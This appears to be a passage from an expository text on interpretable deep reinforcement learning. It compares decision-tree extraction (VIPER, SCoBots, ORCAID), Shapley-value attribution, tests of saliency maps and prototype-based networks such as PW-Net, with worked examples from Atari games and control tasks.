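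5.68 − 0.419 × 8.85 + 0.190 × 4.40 + 0.0651 × 8.25 + 0.272 × 12.54 ≈ 6.76,

which rounds to 7, so the agent takes action number 7. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but nobody can tell whether the 8.85 has to do with a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit. When the researchers had a language model put a tree's choice into words, the result was that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The formula is simulatable but not decomposable.

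The LunarLander models in the same study take physical quantities as inputs. One path through a tree amounts to "if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is no more than 0.02, fire the main engine", a rule that an engineer can read and disagree with. But readable inputs do not make a policy good. A policy that rounded a weighted sum of the same quantities to an action number crashed the lander.

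The network that produced the 16 numbers is an *encoder*, the part of an agent that turns a raw state into numbers that later layers use. Many designs put a readable layer on top of the encoder. In a concept bottleneck, the encoder must output properties that people have named. A prototype component compares the encoder's output with stored examples. In both cases, a person can follow the last step but not how the encoder got from the picture to the numbers.

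Names can make this gap harder to notice. For example, a Pong agent's last layer might contain the rule "if the ball is above the paddle, move up", while the encoder computes the number labelled "ball height" from the opponent's paddle. The rule would look right to a reader, but the agent would be using the same shortcut as the earlier Pong agents. Someone would have to test the encoder to find the fault.

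It is therefore more accurate to describe individual components as interpretable, rather than the whole agent, and to say how interpretable they are and to whom. In this imaginary agent, the last layer is easy to follow but the encoder is not. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with only a light constraint, such as a rule that estimated risk must not fall as a certain measurement rises. A buyer who hears that an agent is interpretable should ask which part people can read, what its inputs mean and whether anyone has tested its interpretability with the people who will use it.

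### Readable designs or direct interpretation

Rudin argues that when decisions have serious consequences, developers should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

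A copy that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly can still misrepresent how the model computes them, because it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could have produced those predictions without using race directly.

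Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. But her evidence comes mostly from single predictions based on tables of named features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and high-performing.

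In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend studying the trained network itself rather than restricting its design or extracting a simpler model. One such method, activation patching, replaces some of the network's internal values with values from another input and records how the output changes. They argue that interpretable designs are too rigid for complex tasks, especially when several agents interact, and often reduce performance. They concede that direct methods can make people believe they understand a network when they don't, and that nobody has a set of correct explanations to check the results against.

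Rudin's argument about imperfect copies has less force against these methods because they do not try to copy the network. The claim "This agent follows the opponent's paddle" can be true without predicting every move, and researchers can test it by hiding the paddle. But a true claim may be incomplete, since researchers who find one shortcut in a network do not know how many remain. They can read the whole policy if it is small and its inputs are accurate.

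The evidence on whether readable designs scale is mixed. The results on Seaquest and the walking robot support Poupart and colleagues, whose paper proposes research directions and does not compare the two approaches experimentally. By contrast, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports readable programs that match the networks they imitate. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) shows that a small tree can solve certain mazes optimally, although Kohler and colleagues object that calling a policy a tree does not establish that people can read it.

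An experiment would help to decide between the two positions. Researchers could train readable and black-box agents on the same tasks, plant known shortcuts in both, and give two groups of people the same amount of time to find them. One group would read the readable agents' policies, and the other would apply direct methods to the black-box agents. The researchers would count the shortcuts found and the false alarms, and test whether people could predict the agents' actions in unfamiliar states. They would repeat this with more features and more agents. If the readable agents earned similar returns and people found more of their faults, Rudin would be right for those tasks. If the readable agents' returns fell further behind as the tasks grew, while direct methods kept finding the planted faults, the case for direct interpretation would be much stronger.

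For now, Rudin's position is most convincing for agents using a small number of named measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. An agent using camera images needs an encoder, so even if its last layer is readable, people will need direct methods to check the rest.

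## Components that link named features to actions

If an agent's state already consists of named measurements, such as heights, speeds and distances, its designers can compute the action from them with a function that people can follow. The simplest is a weighted sum, like the three scores in the Mountain Car policy. Another is a decision tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes trees in which each test compares one feature with a cut-off value. Writing out every path from the top of a tree to a leaf gives a list of if-then rules. When the raw input is a picture, designers can put a concept bottleneck in front of one of these functions, so that the function receives only properties that people have named.

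Trees and rules are harder to train by trial and error than neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, but a test in a tree sends a state down one branch or the other. Researchers therefore often train a network first and then distil it into a readable form.

### Extracting a tree from a network

A popular method for doing this is VIPER. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed it to obtain trees simple enough for a computer to prove facts about them. It works in rounds:

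1. The trained network plays some episodes, and the program records each state with the action the network chose.
2. The program adds these records to those from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training sample from the records, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. It fits a decision tree to the sample with a standard tree-building algorithm.
5. The new tree plays the next episodes. The program records the states the tree reaches, but pairs them with the actions the network would have chosen there. It then goes back to step 2.

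After the last round, the program keeps the best of the trees. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes.

Letting the tree play deals with a problem described earlier, that one wrong move can take a copy into states the original never visited. Here the network supplies the right action for those states too. An older algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. What VIPER adds is the weighting in step 3:

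weight of a state = value of the state − lowest Q value among its actions

VIPER weights states by much the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to rank them, so the self-driving car's ten-mile junction again gets a weight of 0. VIPER would never put that junction in the training sample, so the tree might turn either way there. This makes VIPER better at producing a replacement for an agent than a copy for studying it. Either turn earns the same return, but anyone who consulted the tree to learn which way the original car turns at ten miles could get the wrong answer.

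Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why the number of times a copy agrees with the best policy is a poor guide to its return. Suppose the largest reward, 30, lies through a side exit one square before the left end, and a reward of 29.5 lies at the right end. A copy that always moves left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the side exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A copy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere but earns 29.5.

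The weighting also makes the trees much smaller. The table gives the number of nodes (tests and leaves) in the smallest tree that reached each score in Pong.

| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Raising the score from 20 to 21 took six times as many nodes. For cart-pole, a task about balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum return. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 96 per cent of the network's return but had 9,757 nodes, more than anyone would read.

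*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAGGER's, do not give the best possible return for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out another limit of imitation, which is that the extracted tree performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well. A different strategy might suit a tree better, but a method that copies the network cannot search for one.

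The benefit of a small tree is clearest in a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test episodes. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the tree and the game's physics as logical formulas and had a solver search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They added one test to the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, ran the solver again and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. The original network did not lose from that particular position, but they could not tell whether it would lose from others.

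The Atari experiment also shows how the choice of features limits what a tree can reveal. The tree's inputs were the motion of the ball and of the player's own paddle, but not the opponent's paddle, whereas the teacher network saw the whole screen. If that network followed the opponent's paddle, as later Pong agents did, the tree would have reproduced its moves using the ball, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height. The tree would probably be a sounder policy than the network, but it would not reveal the network's shortcut.

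### Objects, relations and a tree

VIPER needs named features, which a camera or game screen does not provide. The tree agents that exposed the shortcut in Pong are called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). Delfosse and colleagues designed them to turn images into actions in three stages, each with an output that people can inspect.

First, an object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each has a type, such as "ball" or "flag", a current and previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation. Next, a relation extractor applies a fixed set of hand-written functions to compute the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed and velocity, and the point where one object will meet another's path. Finally, an action selector uses these numbers to pick the move. It starts as a small neural network trained with proximal policy optimization,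 which VIPER then converts into the decision tree that plays the game.

In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags. In one state, the tree's output was to go right because the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Someone who knows the rules can judge whether that makes sense without knowing anything about the network that preceded the tree.

Earlier concept bottlenecks mostly described properties of single objects in still images, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Relations between objects matter more to an agent, since the choice of where to move a paddle depends on the ball's height relative to the paddle's.

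The table gives average scores over three training runs for each kind of agent. For the guided agents, people removed features they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Black box | Tree | Guided tree | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
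| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, because the black-box agents had no human help. The unguided trees did much better in Asterix and Kangaroo and about as well in most other games. In Skiing, both kinds of agent did worse than random play, which scores about −17,100.

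However, these black-box agents were weak by the usual standards. All the agents in the table played a version of the games that sometimes repeats the player's last move at random. Black-box agents trained by the same method, but with limits on the size of rewards, averaged 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo in an older version without this feature. Delfosse and colleagues report no tree scores for that version. Their results show that readable agents can match black-box agents under one set of conditions, but it remains unclear whether they can match the best ones.

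Named features also make it easy to write extra rewards, but these rewards don't necessarily work well. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it down the slope.

### What the trees need from their inputs

The object extractor read almost perfect positions from the console's memory, so Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a more realistic detector by making the extractor miss 5 per cent of objects and adding random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with these errors played about as well as those trained without them in every game except Kangaroo.

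This result is encouraging, but the agents in the test still used a neural network to select actions. Nobody tested the trees, which may well be more sensitive because each branch depends on a sharp cut-off. If the skier is 17 pixels from the flag and both positions have errors of this size, the measured distance would drop below 15 in about a third of frames, and the tree would take the wrong branch. Delfosse and colleagues suggest smoothing the positions over time. They also note that performance falls when the extractor is replaced with one that learned to find objects without labels.

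Removing the relations made the neural-network selectors noticeably worse only in Seaquest, but it made the tree selectors worse in six of the nine games. A network can subtract one height from another by itself, while a tree of this kind can only compare one number at a time with a cut-off.

In Pong, for example, a decision tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle with one test if the vertical distance between them is a feature. Without that feature, the tree has to divide the paddle's possible vertical positions into bands and check the ball separately in each. The positions range from 34 to 190 pixels and the paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the tree needs about ten bands. With ten, it has nine tests to separate the bands and one test of the ball in each, or 19 in total. The policy is almost the same, but a reader has to work out that the 19 tests together check whether the ball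 is above the paddle.

Someone must therefore think of the useful relations beforehand. Distances and speeds are natural choices for Pong, but they are not enough for Ms. Pac-Man, where success depends on the route through a maze. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes to future work.

### Rules for continuous actions

The Atari trees choose from a short list of moves, but a robot's motor needs a number. A tree with one fixed number in each leaf needs many leaves to follow a smooth curve. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two changes. A test can compare a weighted sum of several features with a cut-off, so a single test can draw a sloping boundary. Each leaf computes the action as a weighted sum.

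The program runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that very common states do not dominate. It makes small random changes to the cluster centres and records the network's action in each resulting state. It then builds the tree, drops features that contribute little, and merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both. Finally, it runs the resulting rules and collects more examples where their actions differ from the network's, much as VIPER does.

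For a version of Mountain Car in which the engine's force can take any value, this produced two rules. They use the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- If any of three linear conditions on *x* and *v* holds, the force is 0.8*x* + 0.4.
- Otherwise, the force is 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9.

When *x* and *v* are both 0.5, the first formula gives 0.8 and the second gives −0.85, which are strong pushes in opposite directions. The two rules achieved the same return as the network. Their size is 16, counting the conditions and every nonzero weight.

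Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their ORCAID rules with three other kinds of copy of the network on nine control tasks. Ordinary trees and a method called RuleFit sometimes earned less than 75 per cent of the network's return. Cubist, an older rule-learning program, came close to ORCAID on most tasks and did slightly better on half-cheetah, but its models were always larger than ORCAID's. ORCAID was slow on the harder tasks, taking 30 minutes on half-cheetah compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

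They also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. A walking robot should usually treat left and right alike, so they mirrored a rule, let it override the network in the mirrored situation, and checked whether the return rose. On a task that involves balancing two linked poles, 38 per cent of attempts raised the return, by at most 5 per cent. On half-cheetah, 14 per cent of attempts raised it, fewer than the 19 per cent for mirrored rules from ordinary trees.

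The evidence that people can read these rules is weaker. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a human survey for future work and had six language models rate the rules from 1 to 5. For Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and an ordinary tree 2.1. For the two most complex robots, the ordinary trees scored slightly higher than ORCAID, by 2.8 to 2.6 and 3.0 to 2.6. A likely reason is that half-cheetah's state has 17 features. A weighted sum of several joint angles and speeds is easy to calculate, but it rarely has the plain meaning that Lipton's test of decomposability requires.

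Another approach is to learn rules in formal logic. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) have people define true-or-false statements about the situation, and a program searches for combinations of these statements that fit the agent's recorded choices. They measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour separately for each action. This is useful because a single average can be high even if the rules fail for a rare but important action.

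### Dividing the credit among features

People who cannot replace a network with a readable function can instead estimate how much each input contributed to an action. For pictures, they usually do this with a saliency map. One way to make a map is to calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Another is to blur or cover part of the picture and measure how the output changes. Atrey and colleagues point out that the second method creates pictures the game could never produce, so the network's response to them may mean little.

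For named features, researchers often use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players who produce a result together. For example, if two parties in a parliament have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a law needs a majority, then any two parties can pass it. When the parties join a coalition one at a time, each party completes the majority in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with 2 seats.

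To explain an agent, Beechey and colleagues treat the features as the players and the probability of an action as the result. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when the feature becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known. With two features, there are only two orders:

credit for feature 1 = ½ [P(1 known) − P(none known)] + ½ [P(both known) − P(2 known)]

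Here P is the probability of the action given the features that are known. The credits always add up to the difference between P when all features are known and P when none are. This is the only rule for assigning credit that meets that condition and a few other basic fairness requirements, such as giving equal credit to features that contribute equally.

The self-driving car's road sign has two features, an arrow and a distance. Suppose the car follows the arrow and never uses the distance. To explain its right turn at the ten-mile junction, we need to know how likely a right turn would be if part of the sign were unknown. We can average over the states the car visits that match the known part. Only one junction has a sign for ten miles, and the car always turns right there, so knowing only "10 miles" gives a right turn a probability of 1. If we instead treat the two features as independent,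 "10 miles" could appear with either arrow, and the probability is 0.5.

| | Matching states | Independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrow known | 1 | 1 |
| Distance known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the arrow** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Credit for the distance** | **0.25** | **0** |

For example, the credit for the distance in the first column is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The distance gets half the credit even though the car never uses it. Beechey and colleagues get the same two sets of values for this junction by imagining two cars that react differently when part of the sign is missing.

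Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much information each feature carries about the action, and the second measures how much the policy depends on each feature as an input. Beechey and colleagues mainly use matching states, partly because treating features as independent means considering combinations that never occur, such as a right arrow with "2 miles". But a reader who sees "distance: 0.25" will probably assume that the car uses the distance. Computation is also a problem because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice researchers estimate Shapley values from samples.

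In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to explaining actions. They argue that an explanation should not treat the difference between a car steering left by 0.12 and by 0.15 as important, since both avoid a collision. They look instead for the parts of the picture that the agent needs to earn the same reward. That makes sense for small differences in steering, but because their method explains outcomes, it could leave out the sign at the ten-mile junction.

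### When two features move together

The trouble with the arrow and the distance arises whenever two features go together in training. Imagine a simplified Pong agent that computes

score = *a* × (height of the ball) + *b* × (height of the opponent's paddle) − (height of its own paddle)

and moves up if the score is positive and down if it is negative. One policy has weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it follows the ball. The other has weights 0 and 1 and follows the opponent.

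| | Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 100 | 99 | 80 | 20, up | 19, up |
| Ordinary play | 60 | 62 | 90 | −30, down | −28, down |
| Opponent moved, ball unchanged | 100 | 60 | 80 | 20, up | −20, down |

In ordinary play, the two policies disagree only when the agent's own paddle is in the narrow gap between the two heights. A difference of a pixel or two rarely loses a point, so they also earn about the same score. A policy with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would do just as well. More episodes of ordinary play would hardly help to tell these policies apart, but moving the opponent while keeping the ball in place does so immediately.

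"The agent moves up because of the ball" can mean several things. It may mean only that the ball's height *correlates with* the action, which is true of both policies and can be established from recordings. It may mean that the policy *uses* the ball's height, which is true only of the policy with weights (1, 0). To establish this, we have to read the weights or change one feature while holding the other fixed. Or it may mean that the ball's height is a *good reason* for moving up, which depends on the agent's purpose and how its environment might change.

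Readers can see which features a readable policy uses, and this explains the agent's behaviour provided that the policy itself chooses the actions. If the policy gives the opponent's position a weight of 1 and the other feature a weight of 0, the agent follows the opponent, however the two features correlate in the recordings. Readers still have to check any encoder that produces the features, and a test in a decision tree has no effect if both of its branches lead to the same action.

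A distilled copy is weaker evidence about the original. If the network follows the opponent but the training sample contains only ordinary play, the copy may have weights (1, 0) and still agree with the network almost everywhere. The same confusion led ProPublica to conclude that COMPAS depended on race. ORCAID partly guards against this by changing each continuous feature at random before recording the network's action. With a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball and the opponent would often be far enough apart to show which one the network follows. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues added this step to keep small errors from accumulating, but it also breaks up correlations. The step works only if the program can present the network with arbitrary combinations of features, which is easy with a list of numbers and harder with pictures.

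### Testing what a saliency map suggests

People who use saliency maps often infer what the agent is trying to do from which parts of the picture are highlighted. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about agents. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind. They used versions of the Atari games that let them change the game itself, for example by moving a brick or an enemy, so that every picture was one the game could really produce. They reasoned that if an agent had learned a concept such as "tunnel", the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves.

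In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and skilled players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the bricks from behind. The agent's saliency map highlights the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent aims for it. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and the paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The saliency evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

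The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. These results did not support the impression from watching the saliency maps. There, enemies seemed to light up more when they came close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby threats.

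The saliency maps also highlighted the score on the Amidar screen, often as strongly as the player. When the researchers reset the score, froze it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down, the agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, yet the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it or which changes would reduce its reward most.

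These tests covered two games, one training method and three explanations, so they don't establish how often saliency maps mislead in general. The Breakout test also didn't check whether the agent aimed at the tunnel in its new position, only whether the saliency moved with the tunnel. But the tests show that a natural reading of a saliency map can be wrong, and almost nobody had been checking such readings.

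Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond by making the maps more systematic and adding the missing experiments. They add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and follow the totals throughout training, rather than interpreting a few pictures by eye. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or a variant of it ended up with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with PPO or A2C.

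The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The two groups with high saliency on the bricks lost nearly all of their score, while the other two played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which had little saliency for any of the agents, made no measurable difference. There were ten agents for each training method. Three other ways of computing saliency gave the same pattern on the bricks.

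In this case the maps correctly indicated which agents would fail, which the scores alone could not have shown. Beylier and colleagues still agree with Atrey and colleagues that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, which is why they changed the bricks. Their test does not show what the DQN agents used the bricks for.

In a second experiment in the same study, a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so the agent could find them either by sight or from its joint angles. The saliency was mostly on the agent's sense of its own body. Other agents, trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, had significantly more saliency on the buttons. Breaking a correlation during training can therefore change what an agent learns to rely on. Moving the buttons also made the task much harder,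 and the agents trained this way averaged −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for the others.

### Whether the feature is a good reason

A complete and accurate account of which features a policy uses does not show whether it should use them. The Amidar agent depended on the score display, and this did no harm in the unaltered game. Most people would still call the score display a bad reason for choosing a path, because they know it has no effect on the enemies. That knowledge comes from understanding the game, and neither a tree nor a map contains it.

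People can disagree about such judgements. Someone sure that Pong will never change could defend an agent that follows the opponent's paddle, while someone who expects changes would object. A readable policy at least lets them see that they disagree about whether the game will change.

Designers also make these judgements before training, when they decide which features an agent may use, and their judgements can be wrong. For the guided Boxing agents, Delfosse and colleagues removed several features they considered unimportant, including the boxers' previous positions and speeds. The average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0, which suggests that at least some of those features had been good reasons.

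## How a prototype component chooses an action

A *prototype* component stores example states and chooses an action by measuring how similar the present state is to each of them. The most similar examples have the most influence over the action, so a user can look at them to see why the agent acted as it did. People often explain their own judgements in a comparable way, by pointing to a similar case when they recognise a situation but can't list its features. A decision tree, by contrast, can test only features that someone has named.

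### Recognising birds by their parts

The idea comes from image recognition. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network") and trained it to tell 200 species of bird apart. Its encoder turns a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid, with between 128 and 512 numbers in each cell. The network has ten prototypes for each species, each of which is the encoder's output for a small patch of one training photograph. Given a new photograph, the network compares each prototype with all 49 cells and keeps its closest match. It turns the distance of each match into a similarity score, then adds up the weighted scores for each species.

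In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, compared with 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the resulting explanation is that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the stored ones.

Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, pulling at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushing patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers with no matching picture, so the program replaces it with the encoder's output for the nearest patch of a training photograph of the same species. After that, the picture a user sees is the one the network uses for its comparisons.

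Chen and colleagues tried six encoders. Adding prototypes raised accuracy for two and lowered it by at most 3.5 percentage points for the other four. They stress that the network reaches its answer through these comparisons, so the explanation is not post-hoc.

### The Prototype-Wrapper Network

An agent has no correct labels to learn from, so ProtoPNet's training method cannot be applied directly. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, solved this by starting with an agent that already performs well and using its actions as the labels. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps most of that agent but replaces its last layer with a comparison to prototypes. Each prototype is a whole state rather than a patch of an image. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the code's accompanying notes,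 gives the example of a racing car with prototypes for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation, which has five steps:

1. The original agent's encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, a separate small network, the *projection*, turns that list into a new one. The prototype state goes through the same encoder and the same projection.
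3. The program measures the squared distance between the two new lists and converts it into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each action.
5. If the agent has a fixed list of moves, it takes the move with the highest total. If an action is an amount, such as how far to turn the wheel, the total sets the amount.

Each prototype has its own projection, so each comparison can depend on different aspects of the state. A sharp bend ahead might make a state similar to the braking example, while the direction of the bend matters only for the steering examples.

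People set some of these parts by hand, and the rest come from two separate rounds of training.

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Training of the original agent, then frozen |
| Prototype states | People choose them |
| Weights | People choose them |
| Projections | Training to copy the original agent's actions |

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, describe the second round of training for a network of the same design. They run the original agent and record its states and actions. They feed each recorded state to the new network, compare the network's action with the recorded one, and adjust only the projections to reduce the difference. They set the weights by hand because learned weights could tie one prototype to several unwanted actions. A prototype labelled "charge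 the battery" might then also affect the hydrogen equipment.

The table does not show that the numbers representing a prototype change during training. People choose the prototype state and it stays fixed, but it passes through a projection that is still being learned. Training therefore determines what makes another state similar to the example people chose.

Researchers disagree about whether a PW-Net is interpretable by design. Kenny and colleagues say that it is, whereas Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describe its explanations as post-hoc. As with a distilled tree, the answer depends on whether the PW-Net or the original agent chooses the actions. In Borzillo and colleagues' tests on Pong, a PW-Net matched the original agent's action in about 89 per cent of states. If used to explain that agent, it would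 have explained the wrong action in roughly one state in nine.

### From distances to an action

PW-Net takes its similarity score from ProtoPNet:

sim = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d² is the squared distance between the projected state and the projected prototype, and ln is the natural logarithm. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the two are identical and sets the highest possible score. The scores below use ε = 0.0001.

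| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

The score rises steeply as a state gets very close to a prototype and is nearly zero when the state is far away, so distant prototypes have little effect on the action.

Suppose a car can turn left or right and has one prototype for each, a left bend and a right bend. The current state is at a squared distance of 0.25 from the left bend and 4 from the right bend:

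- left: ln(1.25 / 0.2501) ≈ 1.61
- right: ln(5 / 4.0001) ≈ 0.22

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own action and 0 for the other, the totals are 1.61 for left and 0.22 for right, so the car turns left. A user would see pictures of the two stored bends and a sentence such as "The car is turning left because this situation is more like the left bend (1.61) than the right bend (0.22)."

Xiong and colleagues use the same scores to set an amount. Their agent runs a solar plant with a battery and hydrogen storage, and the state includes the electricity price, the solar output and the battery's charge level. One prototype is a typical moment for charging the battery, when electricity is cheap, the sun is strong and the battery is low. Another is a typical moment for discharging it, when electricity is expensive, there is little sun and the battery is full. The charging prototype has a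 weight of 1 and the discharging prototype a weight of −1. The agent multiplies each score by its prototype's weight and adds the results. With the scores from the car example, the total is 1.61 − 0.22 = 1.39, which is positive, so the battery charges. If the two scores were equal, the battery would neither charge nor discharge.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the scores don't fully support the sentence about the two bends. Each prototype has its own projection, and two projections may not measure distance on the same scale. If the projection for the left bend produced numbers twice as large, the squared distance would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the score would fall from 1.61 to 0.69, even though the road and the stored picture were the same.

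When the action is an amount, the scores must also have the right size. For example, if the original agent charges the battery at a rate of 0.5 and the discharging prototype is too far away to matter, the projection has to place the state at a squared distance of about 1.54 from the charging prototype, which gives a score of 0.5. To copy a rate of 1, the squared distance has to be about 0.58. The score therefore partly reflects how strongly the original agent acted, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the two situations have little in common.

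### What the encoder treats as similar

The main objection to PW-Net is that its distances come from the encoder and the projections, whose calculations people cannot follow. The network may rate the current road as similar to a stored left bend for some reason other than the bend, but a user who sees the two side by side will naturally assume that they are similar because both roads bend left.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the problem in ProtoPNet. They changed some of the pixels in photographs that the network classified correctly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph instead of the head, with a higher score than before.

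Tiny changes designed to mislead a network are rare in ordinary use, so a second experiment in the same study is more worrying. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species. When they tested the network on new photographs of those species, the scores dropped sharply if the photographs were uncompressed, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to recognise those species by the traces of compression. The prototypes did not reveal this shortcut, because a prototype can show a wing even when the network is responding to the compression.

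Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, manipulated a more recent prototype network so that its stored examples were pictures of cars. The network still classified birds with 85 per cent accuracy. So a prototype network can work well even when the examples it displays are meaningless to people.

Even when the likeness is real, a picture does not show which aspect of it matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes. Names can also help. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a later method, the Concept-Wrapper Network, that explains a self-driving car's decisions with concepts instead of examples. These names need checking, as in any concept bottleneck.

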